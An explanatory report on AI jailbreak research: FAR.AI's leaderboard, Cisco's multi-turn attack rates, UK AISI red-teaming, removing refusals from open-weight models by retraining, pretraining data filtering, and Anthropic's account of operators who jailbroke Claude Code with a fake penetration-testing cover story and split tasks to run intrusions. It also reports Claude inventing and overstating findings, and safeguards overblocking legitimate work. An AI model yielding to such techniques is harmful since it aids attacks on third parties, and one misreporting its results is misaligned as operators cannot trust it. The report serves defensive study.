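Developers usually test their own safeguards and compare each model with the one before it, so their results do not show whether one company's model is harder to jailbreak than another's. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI announced the ranking on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

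### How the test works

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by disguising it as a gap in a document for the model to complete. Another 21 add something to the prompt, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, and 17 change its form, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image. The last six are fixed follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail. The researchers mostly adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because developers patch exact wordings that circulate widely.

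The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. The researchers tried all 1,500 on each model through its developer's programming interface, so the attacks also had to get past any filters there.

The harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. Half state a harmful aim, and half ask for dangerous technical information without giving a purpose. Outside experts looked for requests in the technical half that would become innocent without the bad intention, and the researchers revised them. For example, without the bad intention, asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd becomes asking how to get a gun.

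FAR.AI tested the combinations in three stages to save money. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Those that passed all three stages counted as universal jailbreaks. The first stage discards few good candidates, since a combination with a 75% chance of success on each request would pass it about 97% of the time. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged it compliant and relevant and found in it at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

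### Results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The table includes jailbreaks that reached 75% in at least one domain. The 448 jailbreaks for Grok overlap, because all the combinations draw on the same 67 techniques. Of the expert's combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's combinations succeeded most in the domains where random search also did well, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

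Both weaker models did much better in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either. Expert guidance found none for Grok 4.5, though it had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. When the researchers sent the biology requests undisguised, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and SpaceXAI's blocked at least 80%. Neither service blocked any of the cyber requests at that stage. This supports FAR.AI's claim that the companies could close many of the gaps with methods they already have. Such filters do not always suffice, however, because SpaceXAI's service also blocked 39% of the undisguised chemical requests and Grok was still easy to jailbreak on chemistry.

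The biology result is less certain than it looks, because the automatic grader missed many successful attacks. Five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and in biology it missed 33%. If it missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the test. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because the hand-labelled answers included 200 from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a successful jailbreak.

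FAR.AI did not report how often the models refuse harmless requests, so the zeros may partly reflect overblocking. Anthropic's service blocked all the undisguised requests before Fable 5 generated any text, and its cyber filters have a deliberately wide safety margin. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models and can inconvenience harmless users. The two top-ranked models may therefore also be the most restrictive, at least on cybersecurity. Grok was too permissive even without a jailbreak. It answered 15 of the 180 technical requests when the researchers made each one ten times, while no other model answered more than one.

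### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The average cost is FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, tests each on a few requests and pays for a full test only if it does well. The expected cost is

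$$C = \bar c \times \left[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{n}{\sum_v w_v} \times d.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $K_1$ is the number of attempts in the short test (8), $K$ is the number in the full test (103), and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test. There are $n$ candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The factor $d$ is 1 if the working candidates are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, since several variations on one idea are harder to find than several separate ideas.

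Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, 5% of candidates pass the short test, and 20 in 1,000 are expected to pass both tests. Each candidate then takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. The attacker tries about 50 candidates to find one that passes both, which takes about 640 attempts and costs about $128 if all the working candidates are different.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs from $102 (chemistry) to $206 (cyber) for Grok, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement gives a much lower figure for Grok in cyber, $24. Neither method includes the red-teamer's wages or the cost of building the toolkit, and an attacker without FAR.AI's tools would pay more. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, because it stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions.

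When no combination works, the sum in the formula is zero and the cost would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical bound instead. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no working combination (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 3 in 1,000 work, which means a random search would need to try at least 333 combinations on average. They estimate that such a search would cost $14,200.

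The $14,200 figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 combinations and found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times as high. Every domain in which random search found nothing gets the same figure, including biology on Grok, so it cannot show whether Claude is harder to jailbreak than GPT. It is also an average, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs differ "over a hundredfold" comes from comparing Grok's simple average with this bound. Under the fuller method, the bound is about 70 times Grok's cost in cyber and 140 times its cost in chemistry.

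### What a clean result leaves open

FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks and left out adaptive ones such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, so a zero in its results does not show that a model would resist an adaptive attack. The researchers tested the models only in conversation, without tools or tasks to carry out, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

FAR.AI acknowledges this and calls the leaderboard a floor. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discoverable version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, should reliably get operational help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. A developer that fails lacks protection that its competitors already use, such as input and output filters or monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal activity. One that passes may still have serious weaknesses. FAR.AI suggests that governments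 could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be reasonable for a minimum, but it would also give developers a reason to train against these particular techniques.

On 3 August, five days after the launch, AI Frontiers reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard, co-wrote the article. The article gives neither a date nor a method for the jailbreak, so the jailbreak may predate FAR.AI's test. Either way, it does not contradict FAR.AI's result, because an attack outside the 1,500 combinations could succeed even though all of them failed.

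OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of a dollar an hour, that is about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200 bound, which suggests that the bound represents only a small fraction of a determined attacker's effort.

FAR.AI promises to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. Its published results come from the weeks of 29 June and 13 July and do not include Claude Opus 5, which the security company F5 added to its own index in August. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) puts Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

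### Longer conversations and expert time

Conley and Chang (2026), researchers at the network-equipment company Cisco, used a different measure in *Proprietary Problems*. They tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually.

| Model | Success rate of single prompts | Success rate of multi-turn attacks |
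|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A model's score on single prompts poorly predicted its performance in longer conversations. Settings also mattered, as turning on Grok's reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish success rates for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and that buyers look closely at any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

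The results for Amazon's models suggest that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates is not due to conversation alone. An attacker who can send several messages can start with the best single prompt, so a multi-turn attack should succeed at least as often on the same requests. But success rates on all three Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower with multi-turn attacks. The most likely reason is that the two tests used different requests and attacks, which may also explain some of the rise for other models.

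Cisco's figures are also not comparable with FAR.AI's. Cisco tested the models without the content filters of a finished product, included milder content such as profanity, and deliberately chose difficult prompts. Because it counted individual attempts, the 11% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 could come from scattered successes that no single technique could reproduce. FAR.AI's zeros do not mean that every attempt failed, because a combination that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a domain would not have counted.

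Britain's AI Security Institute instead measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team and led the work on Boundary Point Jailbreaking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he expects a universal jailbreak to yield accurate answers, a condition that FAR.AI did not test.

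More recently, Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). That was probably GPT-5.5, which was still OpenAI's latest public model when FAR.AI tested it at the end of June and found no universal jailbreak. If so, people who could adapt their attacks took about six hours to get past a model that withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's fixed combinations.

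Expert time reflects what a capable attacker faces more closely than the other two measures do, but the data cover few cases. The 40-fold increase comes from comparing only two models, and the six-hour figure is for a different kind of request. The testers also become more skilled from one model to the next, so their times may understate how much the safeguards have improved. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

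### Reporting a jailbreak

The institute reports its findings to the developers. In an AI Frontiers article, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, write that independent researchers often have no one to report to. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite reporting route. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These bounties admit only selected applicants, require a non-disclosure agreement and grade reports against criteria that participants cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even problems that the company has already fixed. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

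Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open but pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish the findings after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention in June, not to the relative danger of the two subjects.

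Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted parts of a step-by-step guide to making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent, because a record that they knew about a risk could help someone sue them for negligence.

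Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to keep reporting channels open all year, publish their grading criteria, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who is submitting reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and publish statistics on how long repairs take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

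Google objects that jailbreaks are unsuited to this kind of programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both have a point, since Anthropic soon blocked the technique in Amazon's report, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking still got past the company's filters in a later test. A publication deadline works better for flaws that can be fixed quickly. But a jailbreak is worth reporting even if nobody can fully fix it, because the developer can watch for its use and warn others.

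### Does safety depend on the weakest model?

Google and SpaceXAI, whose models did worst in FAR.AI's test, are thus also among the companies that are hardest to warn. FAR.AI argues that this endangers everyone, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If $C_i$ is the cost of jailbreaking model $i$, the attacker pays only

$$\min_{i \in A} C_i,$$

where $A$ is the set of models that the attacker can reach and that are capable enough to help. Making the best-protected model in the set even safer would not change this minimum.

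The argument is strongest for help that many models can give, such as writing common malware, and weaker where one model is far more capable than the rest. An attacker looking for software flaws that only Fable 5 could find would gain nothing from jailbreaking Grok, so Fable 5's safeguards would matter no matter how weak its competitors' safeguards were.

FAR.AI also assumes that attackers will try several models to find one with weak safeguards, but its test did not measure whether they do. Trying several models takes time and gives each company a chance to notice. Some groups seem willing to make the effort. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons and design explosives. Such groups could also use a public ranking to choose which model to attack first. FAR.AI withheld the details of the successful jailbreaks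 and gave the companies a full report before publication.

The leaderboard covers only closed models, but the least protected model available to an attacker may be an open-weight one. Timm and colleagues used an open-weight model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to build their test. It wrote most of the harmful requests and answered each request ten times, and they used the compliant answers to make the grading checklists. They do not say whether those answers were accurate, and an attacker might get better ones from Grok or Gemini. But if DeepSeek's answers are good enough, stronger filters on the commercial models will not stop an attacker who can download DeepSeek and run it without filters.

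## Deep Ignorance: keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids the classifiers and account bans described so far, and can also train the model further to change its behavior. The only safeguards that come with the download are those in the weights, the model's parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a safeguard last by removing hazardous biology from the model's training text, so that it would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal.

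### How easily refusals come off

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is also stored in its weights, but it is easy to remove. Microsoft (2026) found that a very small amount of retraining undid the safety training of 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models also became more permissive about kinds of harm that the retraining did not cover. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that companies can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by customising it on common, harmless data.

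Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, lists more than 6,000 whose refusals were removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The maker of one tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that models altered with it had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). That figure is his own count, and it does not show how people used the models.

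### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues work at EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models), Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio comes with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

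The filter has two stages, like Anthropic's cascades. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a Llama model compiled from the papers. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checks the rest and rejects those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

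The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the second stage and discards everything the blocklist flags, including many harmless documents. The weak filter also uses only the blocklist for the main part of training, but applies both stages to the higher-quality text used at the end.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The control had the same design and amount of training, but its data was not filtered. The filtered models were trained on some documents more than once to make up for those removed.

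The original WMDP-Bio questions are a poor test of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second test, the model never sees the choices side by side, and the choice to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

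| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, choices not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the second test, the filtered models scored almost at chance. On the first, they still scored roughly half as far above chance as the unfiltered model, so "ignorance" slightly exaggerates the effect. General ability hardly changed. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average, but this comes mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage and is not good evidence that filtering makes models more capable.

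### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the WMDP-Bio papers. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

The comparison included Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later defeated. It scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. Before retraining, it suppressed knowledge of threat-related biology about as well as filtering did. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made it ineffective, while the filtered models learned no threat-related biology from those articles.

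A model that refuses to answer usually still has the knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that safety training is shallow, so an attacker who retrains the model has little to undo. This can take very little data, and the data need not contain any dangerous facts. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker must find suitable material and teach it the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so filtering the data at that stage could make a big difference.

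The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what the model saw in training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a retraining run of this length would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues claim that their models resisted up to that point. Even a run ten times as long would cost less than $1,000.

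O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap and expect data to be the main obstacle for attackers. The WMDP paper reports a cost of more than $200,000 for its datasets and questions, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group, and once one group had retrained a model and posted it online, everyone else could download it. The safeguard therefore has to make retraining too expensive for the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result.

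### What filtering does not remove

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the relevant paper's abstract. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, and an agent with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. Deep Ignorance argues that a model adds little in such cases because a person could read the search results directly. That is true of an expert, but a beginner may need the model to explain the paper.

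Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than ordinary ones. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime can emerge from almost any text.

The same reasoning suggests that filtering would be a poor defence against cyberattacks, although *Deep Ignorance* did not test this. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as debugging it, and a model meant to write code has to be trained on material that teaches debugging. Filtering out exploits and malware might keep a model from learning some specific techniques, but the model could probably work out others from its general knowledge of software.

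Model size is another limit. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens was not competitive even with other models of its size, and the leading open-weight models are far larger.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect changes with size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, while keeping biology. Their filter hides individual words and phrases, so a mostly harmless document can stay in the training data. To measure the effect, suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation $C$ predicts medical text with an average error of $\ell$. If an unfiltered model could reach the same error with computation $C_0(\ell)$, the slowdown is

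$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}.$$

For the largest models, $S$ was about 30 when Rathi and Radford removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed individual tokens. The token-filtered model knew as much medicine as an unfiltered model given less than a seven-thousandth of the training. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

The retraining results were less dramatic. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents but reported an advantage of more than tenfold over other safeguards. The two results do not contradict each other, since the subjects, models and rival methods differed, but they show that the advantage of filtering varies.

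Rathi and Radford also found that a model ignorant of a subject can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model with the token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model with the document filter, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

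*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training a model to get worse at predicting medical text while it learned from filtered data. At one billion parameters, an attacker trying to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

The least encouraging results concern models that process protein sequences instead of language. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. But retraining on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so these models get little protection from the scarcity of data that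 O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely release a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). That reason now looks weak, at least for protein models.

It is unclear what happens at the scale of the leading language models. The data needed for recovery, as a share of the original training, grew with model size in the protein models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's language models.

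### What developers do now

Some filtering of training data is already common. Maiwald and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the examples. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned such filtering said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result, so outsiders could not compare their filtering with the method in *Deep Ignorance*.

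A developer can also test how dangerous an attacker could make a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, reports that the retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This test is more relevant than counting refusals, because attackers can remove refusals once they have the weights. However, attackers can keep improving their methods and tools after the test.

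Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM, released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staff of Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, describe the release in the framework by Tse and colleagues. They recommend full release for low-risk models, staged or restricted access for riskier ones, and no release for those that cross a red line. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor it or restrict its users later.

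A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still respond, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. A company with a commercial interest in open release helped develop the framework, which leaves developers to judge the risks of their own models.

### Should developers release the weights?

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Some safety research, including *Deep Ignorance* itself, also requires access to the weights. Hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model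 without sending private data elsewhere.

A recent incident at Hugging Face illustrates the first argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company wanted to use AI to investigate, but the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. It used open-weight models instead.

Supporters of openness argue that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines and existing models, open or closed. By that measure, an open model no more capable than Grok adds little risk, since Grok is cheap to jailbreak. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, argues in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information is only one small step towards a biological attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain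 materials and build, test and release the agent. But her team found that removing the safeguards from capable open-weight models was trivial and cheap. She doubts that fully tamper-resistant models will ever exist, and recommends adding obstacles elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Developers who apply this measure to one release at a time can miss a growing total risk, a weakness it shares with the severity scales for jailbreaks. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would end up 63% higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the latest increase.

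The strongest argument for caution is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 after the government's directive, and it could ban accounts when it found people using Claude in ways that might support the development of biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model would probably not learn of such misuse and could not stop it. A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later, when testers know more about the risks, but researchers and defenders go without the model until then. Delay makes most sense for models well ahead of anything already available, because those releases could add the most risk.

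## The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off the user. In September 2025, Anthropic found hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies, and cut off their access. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers were Claude's own users, so they used a jailbreak rather than prompt injection. But they wanted Claude to carry out attacks, whereas most people who jailbreak a chatbot want it to explain something.

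### How the operators used Claude

The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a framework that ran many instances of Claude Code and connected them to common, mostly open-source security-testing tools. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Claude's safety training should have made it refuse. To get around this, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. The framework also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Filters such as the Constitutional Classifiers are known to be vulnerable to this kind of splitting, but here software split the tasks and reassembled the results. Claude did some of the splitting, so at least one instance probably saw more of the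 plan, and the cover story must have mattered most for that instance.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. People decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In its shorter post of the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

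Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the detection to Congress that December, in testimony that appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic runs several automatic systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyberattacks and the pattern-matching rules that security teams use to recognise malware. One of these systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they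 found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first attack.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not name the victims. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations could have looked for on their own networks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that little in Anthropic's report was verifiable. The site contrasts the report with an October report by the security firm Volexity, which included such traces for another group that seemed to be using language models.

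Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic sells a closed model and Meta had released open-weight ones, so both had a commercial interest in the argument, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic's account of the campaign is accurate.

Others doubted that the campaign was important. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compare AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attackers much more capable. The article also questions how useful the automation was, since so few attacks succeeded. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" while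 stonewalling everyone else. But the 90% figure refers to Claude's share of the work, and Claude could have complied with requests much less often than that.

A low success rate also matters less if each attempt takes little human effort. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. It would then get as many successful intrusions as before even if its success rate fell by the same factor.

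This calculation assumes Anthropic's estimate is accurate, but the estimate is hard to interpret. The company based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. Ordinary scanning software also performs thousands of steps without human help, so a large share of the steps may require little of the skill. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the campaign's peak. Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

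Anthropic has since answered some of the criticism. Graham testified that the company had shared indicators privately with partners, including other AI developers, and acknowledged that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. He also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) matched the group's behaviour to 30 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Djnn had listed the lack of such a mapping among the first report's omissions.

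Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, includes indicators of compromise for several later groups. According to WDBO, it also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts. Outsiders can therefore check more of the evidence in the later cases, but the account of GTG-1002 still depends largely on Anthropic's own statements.

### How this differs from jailbreaking a chatbot

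When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the harmful material is usually in the answer, and a filter that reads the whole exchange can often recognise it. GTG-1002 instead did harm through a long series of tool calls, in sessions that could span several days. Many of the calls would have looked the same in an authorised test. For example, a request to check whether a password works looks the same whether or not the password is stolen.

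Blocking a single step is also less effective, because an automated framework can reword the request or give it to another instance and continue the attack. But hosted agents give the defender one advantage, because the attacker has to keep using the agent and the provider can see every request. A chatbot user, by contrast, can leave with the answer after one exchange.

### Testing whether agents refuse

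Developers also want to know whether an agent will refuse a harmful task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 110 tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In one task, the agent has to find a forger and order a fake passport by email. Each task requires two to eight tools, all harmless imitations of real ones.

A program checks whether the agent made the right tool calls with the right details, and gives partial credit for completing some of the steps. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email asks for a passport. Each task also has a harmless version on a similar subject, which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

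If an agent refuses a share $r$ of the tasks and scores an average of $q$ on the rest, its overall harm score is roughly

$$H \approx (1-r)\,q.$$

With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 16.7% of the tasks and scored 81.9% on the others. If refused tasks scored zero, its overall score would be about 68%. The measured score was 68.7%, which can be slightly higher because an agent may complete a few steps before it refuses.

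| Model | Tasks refused, no jailbreak | Harm score, no jailbreak | Tasks refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0% | 80.5% |

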